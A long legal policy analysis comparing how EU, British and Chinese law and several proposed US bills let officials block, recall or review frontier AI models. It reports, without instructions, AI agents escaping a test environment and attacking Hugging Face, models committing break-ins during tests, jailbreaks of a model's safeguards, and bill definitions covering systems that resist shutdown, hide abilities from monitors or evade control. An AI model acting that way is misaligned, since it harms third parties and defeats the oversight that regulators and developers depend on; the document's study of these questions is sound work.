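A published statute lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw a model. Except in an emergency, the Commission must hear the developer first, and a court can review its decision. But few people other than the developer can bring a case there, and by late November 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. Many more people can bring cases in British courts, but no British official has a statutory power to block a frontier model, so there is usually no decision to review. China requires companies to file many AI services with officials before launch. A company can in theory contest a refusal, but no case of one doing so is publicly known.

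### From an alert to a recall

The EU AI Act requires no approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The Commission clears a model by taking no action against it. It can restrict a model through a series of steps, and it publishes the text of each on its website.

A panel of 60 independent scientists can start the process. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and the panel must give its reasons. The Commission can act with or without an alert, but an alert doesn't oblige it to act.

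Suppose the panel reports that a model on sale in Europe helps criminals break into hospital networks. The Commission could first ask the developer for its test records under Article 91, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If these were insufficient, or if officials wanted to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models), the AI Office could test the model itself under Article 92. It would have to consult a board of member-state representatives before doing so.

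The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets the procedure for such tests. Officials can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the weights, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether those experts had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer can object that an expert is not independent.

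If the results are bad, the Commission can request changes under Article 93, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The condition for a recall, the most severe measure, is vaguer, requiring only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably demand more, because the EU principle of proportionality bars officials from going further than their purpose requires. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

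*Article 94* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, gives developers the procedural rights set out in an older product-safety law. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to respond before taking it. In an emergency they can act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Under such a rule, Lutnick could still have acted within a day, but he would have had to give reasons.

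### Is a request an order?

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a developer, but expressly lets it make only the developer's own commitments "binding". However, Article 101 makes failure to comply with a requested measure a separate ground for a fine, provided the Commission shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

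The Commission therefore seems to enforce Article 93 measures through fines. It cannot switch off a model, so a very rich developer could in principle keep selling the model and contest the fine.

The wording also affects when a developer can sue. EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, and Mishcon's *Recital 169*, from the Act's preamble, confirms that they can review all Commission "decisions". The better view is that a developer can sue as soon as it receives a request, although no court has ruled on the point. The courts look at what an act does rather than what officials call it, and a request that a company can be punished for ignoring changes the company's legal position. The Commission might still argue that a request is not a decision and that the developer must wait to be fined.

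The July regulation gives the Commission a more direct power. In urgent cases, it can issue a decision ordering that a model be kept off the market, based only on a *prima facie* finding that the developer broke the Act. The legal basis for this power is doubtful because the Commission wrote the regulation itself, under articles that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines but don't mention interim orders. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, by contrast, provide for such orders in the legislation itself. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The regulation also sets no maximum duration for an interim order, the same defect as in Lutnick's "until further notice".

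A developer facing a fine has stronger rights. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and it can request access to the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read even the confidential documents, so an independent engineer could look for mistakes in the test logs. The developer's employees cannot read the confidential documents, and the internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel are not available to any of them. But file access starts only with the preliminary findings, so a developer that has just received a recall request would have to rely on the weaker rights in the older law.

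CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the draft to include stronger rights of defence. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the draft for providing "much-needed legal certainty".

### Four months of questions

The Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began on August 2, when its model evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

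The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets of letters. In one set, the Office asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

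The Commission soon faced a harder case, after OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then found three break-ins by its own models during tests. In September the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that her officials had learned of some of the incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

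The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* doubt that it applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the Commission can act against an unreleased model, but only after an incident.

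The open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, market removal and fines. Its signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but much longer than the eighteen days the US controls lasted.

### Clementines and the right to sue

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a developer has two months to challenge a Commission decision addressed to it. The case starts in the General Court, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or used its power for an improper purpose.

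Anyone else normally has to show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase very narrowly in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). The Commission had refused to let Germany lower its duty on clementines from outside the European Community, and Plaumann, a German importer, sued. The Court held that the decision affected Plaumann only as an importer of clementines, which anyone could become. A company is individually concerned only if its attributes or circumstances set it apart from everyone else, much as if the decision had been addressed to it by name.

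Legion, the legal software company that sued over Fable in Washington, would probably fail this test, because anyone can build legal software on somebody else's model. A hospital that feared harm from a released model would fail too. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's emission targets were too weak to protect them from climate change. The Court of Justice accepted that climate change may affect each person differently but held that this did not make the targets of individual concern to any of the families. On that reasoning, it becomes harder for any one person to sue over a dangerous model as the number of people it threatens grows.

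The Act gives one group of outsiders, downstream providers, the right to complain that a model's developer broke the rules, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. Downstream providers are companies that build AI systems on another company's model. A provider must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give officials enough information to assess the allegation, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If its complaint leads to proceedings over a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the proceedings without a decision against the developer.

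This right would help a company like Legion if a model on sale in Europe were unsafe, but not if the Commission had taken the model off the market. A hospital does not have this right if it only uses AI or fears an attack by someone who uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to the public, but it excludes complaints about the rules for general-purpose models.

A downstream provider whose complaint leads to no action could cite competition case law. In *Automec* (1992), the General Court held that the Commission need not investigate every complaint about anticompetitive behaviour, but must examine the facts carefully and give reasons for rejecting one. EU judges might extend that duty to AI complaints. EU environmental law goes further by letting campaign groups ask an institution to reconsider certain decisions and then sue over its answer. EU lawmakers could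 give hospitals or safety groups a similar right without amending the treaties.

### Antibiotics and bottling machines

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the best guide to how much evidence the Commission would need for a danger that nobody has yet measured. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, although its expert committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make related medicines less effective, the same concern that the US Food and Drug Administration left unresolved for decades.

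The General Court upheld the ban. The precautionary principle lets officials act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. But they cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, and they need a scientific assessment from independent experts that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. They can reject their experts' opinion only if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

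The British institute's simulated-network results for Mythos Preview would probably be enough to show that the risk of a cyberattack is more than hypothetical, but a second-hand description of a jailbreak probably would not. If the scientific panel had examined a model and found no serious danger, the Commission could still restrict the model, but a paragraph about national security would not be enough to explain why.

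*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) sets a stricter standard for the evidence itself. Tetra Laval, whose Tetra Pak business dominated drinks cartons, wanted to buy a French maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal because it predicted Tetra would use its power over carton customers to win the market for those machines. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had not provided enough evidence.

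The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic matters. But judges must still check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything needed to assess the situation, and can support the conclusion. The Court thought this especially important for predictions, where cause and effect are hard to trace.

Anthropic would have had a strong case under this test, because a decision that ignored the company's comparison of Fable with eight other models would have left out information central to the dispute. But *Pfizer* and *Tetra Laval* support different standards for how certain a prediction must be. Judges might accept a less certain prediction about a model than about a merger, because a model may threaten lives rather than raise prices. They would probably still insist on a complete record. They have more power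 over fines, which they may cancel, reduce or increase themselves under Article 101.

### While the case is pending

Tetra Laval waited about a year for its first judgment, even under a fast-track procedure. Suing in the EU courts does not suspend a decision, so the developer would have to ask the court's president for interim relief. The developer must show that it has a plausible case, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's.

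Many companies fail the second condition, because EU judges usually regard lost sales as reparable with money unless the loss threatens a company's survival. The president refused Pfizer's request to suspend the virginiamycin ban, putting public health before the company's losses. In September 2023 the president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of its advertisements, but a judge at the Court of Justice reversed that decision six months later. A developer trying to put a model back on sale would face stronger objections than Amazon did.

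Unlike the American APA, EU law allows a claim for damages over an unlawful decision, but the breach must be sufficiently serious. Schneider Electric claimed about €1.7 billion after the Commission wrongly blocked its merger with a rival, but recovered only a tiny part of that.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

The EU's leading case on secret evidence concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU froze his assets because he was on a United Nations list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice held that he must at least receive a summary of the reasons. If he disputed those reasons, the EU authorities had to show that they were well founded. The judges then had to check for themselves that at least one reason sufficient to justify the freeze had a solid factual basis. The Court found the freeze unlawful because the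 EU had produced no evidence to answer Kadi's denials.

The Court also ruled that if officials want to rely on evidence, they must show it to the judges, even if they want to keep it from the other side. The judges decide whether security requires that secrecy and, if it does, look for a compromise such as a summary. They also consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the affected person could not answer it. The General Court's rules now let it base a judgment on undisclosed security evidence in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary.

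*Kadi II* goes further than *Ralls*, in which the American judges did not question the President's judgment about the danger. Under its standard, an unsupported claim that a model threatened security would not be enough.

### Britain: plenty of challengers, little to challenge

An applicant for judicial review in England needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. None of its members had a personal stake in the project. The court allowed the case because the issue was important, the group knew the subject well and nobody else was likely to sue. The group won because the statute allowed aid only for sound development and officials had advised that the dam was uneconomic.

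A British AI safety group could probably satisfy this test without finding a hospital to represent. But it would still need a decision to challenge, and a judge could not order the AI Security Institute to stop a release, because the institute has no power to do so. If the institute found a dangerous capability and the developer released the model anyway, the group could complain only that ministers had failed to use another power or create a new one, and courts leave the creation of new powers to Parliament.

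An informal British request to delay a model might be easier to challenge than the American request about GPT-5.6. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal agreed to review decisions of the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, which then had no statutory powers but great influence over the City of London. English judges therefore consider what power a body exercises as well as the legal source of that power. But a claimant would have to prove that ministers made the request and bring the case promptly, within three months of the request at most. The loser usually pays the winner's costs, which deters small groups.

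A British court challenge to an approval can force the government to reconsider, though it may reach the same decision. The Campaign Against Arms Trade argued that ministers should not have licensed arms exports to Saudi Arabia for use in Yemen. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the licensing process was irrational because officials had not tried to determine whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law in past attacks. The government made that assessment in 2020, concluded that any violations were isolated and resumed licensing. The group sued again, and the High Court rejected its case in 2023 after hearing part of the evidence in closed sessions with special advocates.

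If Parliament ever required a government licence to release a frontier model, campaigners could bring much the same case against a clearance. They might win if officials had never asked an obvious question, such as whether the tests covered the version on sale. But officials could then ask it and clear the model again.

### China: filing before launch

Of the three, China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Companies submit their documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the provincial office works with the central one. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file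 can usually complete a simpler registration. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted 302 services for filing and registered another 105.

The regime covers services offered to the public in China, not research or a company's internal use, and its tests mostly concern what a chatbot may say. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Few Western safety rules set numerical limits both on answering questions a model should refuse and on refusing questions it should answer, but the first group includes political questions as well as dangerous ones.

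Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, not a licence, but they test the services, ask for changes and can take months. The related rules on algorithms suggest only a check of the paperwork, giving officials 30 working days to accept a complete file, or to refuse an incomplete one and explain why.

The distinction between a filing and a licence matters in law because a Chinese ministry generally cannot create a licence through its own rules. Officials might therefore argue that a filing involves no decision for a court to review. A company could answer that it cannot launch without one. If that argument succeeded, the company could apply for administrative reconsideration within 60 days. The provincial government would normally hear a case against a provincial office, while the central regulator would reconsider its own decision.

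The company could also sue, usually within six months. Under Chinese law, the agency must then prove that its decision was lawful, and judges can annul a decision that is "obviously inappropriate". These rules favour a developer more than the American rules for export orders do. But the regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, and Chinese courts do not review Party decisions.

Companies may be dissatisfied even though there are no known cases. Officials can keep asking for changes without ever issuing a refusal, and a company that sues them will need their cooperation for its next model. An outsider who thinks officials accepted a dangerous service would have an even weaker case, since Chinese law requires a plaintiff to have a legal interest in the decision.

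## What procedures would the proposed US laws create?

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed laws that would give American officials an express power to stop an AI model, which the European Commission already has. None had passed by the start of December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law will therefore have to avoid a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

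### Amodei's proposal and the case against it

On June 10, 2026, two days before he received Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei published an essay on AI policy. He wanted the government to block dangerous models as it grounds unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). He thought Trump's June 2 order should have gone further by requiring tests for several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Outside auditors would carry out the assessments. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism", which Rozenshtein contrasts with Lutnick's letter.

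The proposal needs both of its parts. A developer racing its rivals can skip a voluntary test, so someone must have the power to require testing. But an official can also use that power to punish a company he dislikes or favour one he likes.

Opponents of licensing doubt that any procedure can prevent this, because officials can use the power to block a model as a bargaining tool. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, Anthropic promised the government computing time, which the company says it did voluntarily. A licensing office could seek such promises from every developer at every release. A right to sue would only partly help, because a company that needs approval again next year has good reason not to sue.

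Licensing also favours big companies, since a review costs a small developer about as much as a large one. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would lock in its own dominance. Licensing delays the release of every safe model, including those that hospitals would use to defend themselves.

These are good objections to an open-ended licence but weaker arguments for leaving the law unchanged, because officials can already put pressure on AI companies. They used an export order against Anthropic and a request against OpenAI, with few legal limits on either. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that both advocates and opponents of AI regulation criticised the June order. Someone who distrusts official power over AI might reasonably support a new statute if it also stopped officials from using these existing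 methods, which two of the current proposals try to do.

### Review before release

The oldest of the bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over whatever officials requested, including code, training data and weights, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The U.S. Senate text would ban deploying such a model without complying and set a fine of at least $1 million a day.

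The ban on deployment sets no minimum test result, although it resembles a licensing requirement. A developer complies by taking part in the testing and handing over the materials, so it could release a model that had done alarmingly badly in the tests. Officials could also block a harmless model without making a finding that a court could examine. They could keep asking for documents, and the developer would not be in compliance until it had supplied them.

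The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

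Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. That is a reasonable argument for involving the NSA, but not for giving it the final decision. A "recommendation" that a developer must follow is effectively an order, and a court would probably treat it as final agency action, much like the advice about endangered fish in *Bennett v. Spear*.

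The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it can produce a deemed clearance that outsiders may be unable to challenge. It also gives the agency an incentive to recommend something before day 60, even if its testers have not finished. A vague recommendation to strengthen the safeguards might be enough to keep the model off the market. Congress could prevent this by requiring the agency to identify the test result behind each recommendation and the change it would accept.

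### Shutdown after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would instead let officials act only after something has gone wrong. Large AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use that ability only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred".

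The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system behaves in an unintended way and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides an ability, intention or action from the people monitoring it
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would do so less if each instance could trigger a shutdown. But it is unclear whether it would cover the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could claim the exception because the attack began in a test, but the government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had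 left.

The fourth kind of incident requires no minimum level of harm. An official could try to apply this category to almost any jailbreak outside a test, since developers do not intend their models to help criminals. The main protection is that the response must be "proportionate".

Under Lieu's bill, the company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no burden of proof or standard of review, so a court would presumably apply the ordinary rule that a challenger must show the decision was unreasonable. An order would have no expiry date, and a company that ignored one could be fined up to $20 million a day.

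### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

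"Imminent" is less restrictive than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and the word applies to the risk rather than the harm. Officials could argue that a foreseeable chance of an attack three years from now is a risk that is present today.

The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new finding. Every order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end it.

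The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to hand over "all information" relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. This would be a large improvement on the verbal evidence that Anthropic says it received, though the bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary would choose the hearing officer.

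No court could review or suspend a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one. The Office of Rep. Trahan's plain-language *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) omits this restriction and mentions only that one court would have exclusive power of review. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order or let it lapse, no final order would follow, and a court might never review it.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. The exception probably would not cover a developer who accepted that the power was constitutional but claimed the Secretary had used it to punish the developer's speech. Anthropic could have brought that claim against Lutnick's letter on the first day, so in this respect the bill might leave developers worse off than they are now. Judges might still find a way to hear the claim,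 because they are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims from court.

After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Congress exempted Lutnick's export controls from this kind of review.

The bill would also bar everyone in the executive branch, "including the President", from acting outside its procedures to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if someone did. The ban might even cover requests like the one about GPT-5.6, but it would apply only if catastrophic risk was a substantial reason for the action. An official who cited a lesser danger could still use export law, and would need less justification than under the bill. Lutnick's letter relied on a regulation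 about foreign military intelligence, so his lawyers would say that the new law did not apply.

The bill does less about cases where the Secretary fails to act against a dangerous model. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their safety measures. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary "for consideration". The Secretary would not have to issue an order or reply. Congress would be notified of each order within three days, but the bill does not require notice of referrals that the Secretary ignores. Third parties worried about the model, such as hospitals, would have no right to ask for a hearing.

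Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold for coverage but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the emergency power will not cover those models.

The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws, require more incident reports and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

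### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. The text remains private, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the main terms. The government could block a model only if it could foresee near-term harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act (over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department.

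The draft would regulate Anthropic, among other companies. The policy framework behind it applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic spent June under a Commerce order, so it would naturally want a judge to review any future order first. It would also gain from the clause overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

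This conflict of interest justifies examining each clause but not dismissing the draft. The role for a judge is easy to defend because Congress has long imposed the same duty on the product-safety regulator. The harm levels deserve more suspicion because, as Baker Botts observes, none of the incidents that leading laboratories recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale. The government would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented harm would happen soon. The draft also seems narrower than Amodei's June essay, in which he wrote of "unacceptable risks" and set no figure. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that it is more confident about some parts than others.

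The table leaves out the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because its ban on deployment does not depend on any finding about the model.

| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Test | Whether the developer has implemented the NSA's recommendations | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Near-term risk above the stated harm levels |
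| Deadline | 30 days, plus 30 | 5 days to reconsider an order | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None reported for the judge |
| If officials miss it | The developer may release the model | The company's petition fails | The order lapses | Not reported |
| Burden of proof | Not reported | Not stated | On the Secretary at the hearing | Presumably on Commerce |
| Court review | Not reported | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Trial court in Washington, after a final order | Before any order |
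| Outsiders | Not reported | No role | Licensed verifiers can refer a danger | Registered evaluators must report a danger |

### Planes and dangerous products

Amodei's comparison with aircraft is useful partly because aviation law limits the regulator as well as the airline. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot, an airline or an aircraft needs to fly. An appeal normally puts the order on hold, but in an emergency the FAA can make the order take effect immediately.

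The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board has five days to decide. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order while the appeal continues. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the FAA's findings of fact do not bind it.

The board can move this fast because it first decides only whether the danger is too urgent to wait for an appeal. A reviewer of the Fable order could likewise have asked only whether a bypass that exposed known flaws had to go offline that night.

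Lieu's bill has the same two time limits, 48 hours and five days. But under his bill, a company would petition the Secretary who had just issued the order, and would lose if the Secretary ignored the petition. An independent reviewer would be the most valuable change to the bill, but Congress would have to create one, because CAISI, which has the expertise, belongs to the Commerce Department. Independence can also be fragile. In 2025 Trump removed a member of the safety board, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

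Product-safety law restricts the regulator more. Under 15 U.S.C. 2061, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can use its emergency power against an "imminently hazardous" product only by filing a case in federal court. The product must present an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The judge can order temporary relief, a recall, refunds or a public warning, and can have the product seized.

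The commission therefore has to persuade somebody else first, and the product stays on sale until it does. The threat of a case can be enough to bring about a settlement. In 1987 the government used this power against the makers of all-terrain vehicles, which had caused hundreds of deaths, and filed a preliminary settlement the same day. Anthropic's draft follows the commission's model. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first, as aviation law does, but omits aviation law's independent review within days.

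### Fable 5 under two of the bills

The June events illustrate this difference in practice. The dates below assume that Anthropic asked for both a hearing and withdrawal of the order on Monday, June 15. For Anthropic's draft, they also assume that the ordinary federal rules on temporary orders apply and that a judge issues a temporary order without hearing from the company.

| Date | What happened | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
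|---|---|---|---|
| June 11–12 | Officials heard of Amazon's finding and spoke to Anthropic | Lutnick gives notice and a chance to fix the flaw, or explains in writing why he can't | Commerce collects sworn evidence |
| June 12 | Lutnick sent his letter | A provisional order takes effect, stating its basis and what would end it | Commerce goes to court, and Fable stays on sale unless the judge agrees to halt it |
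| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff met officials | Congress has the order by now, and Anthropic files its two applications | Anthropic can ask the judge to lift the order, on two days' notice |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 partly returned | The order continues | The temporary order expires unless the judge extends it |
| June 29 | Talks continued | Last day for Lutnick to decide whether to withdraw the order | |
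| June 30 | Lutnick lifted the controls | If he withdraws the order, he must publish his reasons | |
| July 10 | Fable was back on sale | | A temporary order extended once for good cause would end |
| July 15 | | Last day for the hearing decision, after which Lutnick can issue a final order and Anthropic can sue | |
| July 22 | | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it | |

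Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic might have waited more than a month for a judge to hear its case. The actual controls lasted only 18 days, so if Lutnick had withdrawn an order under the Act on June 30, no court would have reviewed it. But Anthropic would have known within a day what it was accused of and what would satisfy him. The public would have learned less, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and withdrawals. Just Security noted that the government never published the June 12 letter.

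Lutnick would have had great difficulty showing that what Amazon found posed a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft would have required him to show this to a judge on June 12, and the judge might well have ruled against him. The FRONTIER Act would have let him alone decide whether the risk was that high until the hearing, which would have been run by an officer who worked for him.

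Anthropic's best argument, that eight other models produced the same result, might have helped it less than expected under the FRONTIER Act. The Act excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model", so the outputs of rival models would not count. This restriction is presumably meant to stop developers from excusing each new model by pointing to the last one. Anthropic would have done better to stress that the flaws were already public.

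Two of the other bills would hardly have affected the events of June 12. Lieu's bill would probably have given officials no power, because the finding came from researchers testing the model and had harmed nobody. Gottheimer's bill might have required Anthropic to give Fable to the NSA by April 10, if the agency used its full 60 days before the June 9 launch. But government testers did attack Fable's safeguards before the actual launch and found no universal jailbreak, so the NSA might also have cleared the model. Amazon would then still have found its bypass two days after release.

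### Are judges too slow, or too inexpert?

Federal courts can move quickly, which matters because a Commerce official could fairly object that a dangerous model might do damage while a judge reads the papers. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. In March 2025, a judge in Washington blocked a set of deportations on the day the case was filed, a Saturday.

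Courts can also resolve larger disputes quickly. On June 15, 1971, the government asked a New York judge to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge granted a temporary order that day, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on June 30. The Fable controls lasted three days longer than the case.

Congress could add deadlines. The aviation board's five-day deadline would suit a first ruling on whether an emergency exists. The FRONTIER Act's 10-day deadline for setting a schedule is much weaker, because a judge could meet it by scheduling a hearing that is months away.

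Expertise is a harder problem. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin issued a temporary order on March 9 and a longer one on March 26, after reading sworn statements from scientists on both sides. In September a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped its case. The judge had acted quickly and carefully, but for six months his orders blocked publication of information that outsiders could work out from public sources. Anthropic made a similar claim about the code that Fable produced.

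Judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides can question them. This can take far too long: in 1996 the judge coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence, and they reported more than two years later. An AI court would need a list of experts with security clearances before an emergency arose. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, already keeps a list of cleared outside advisers, although in most cases it hears only from the government.

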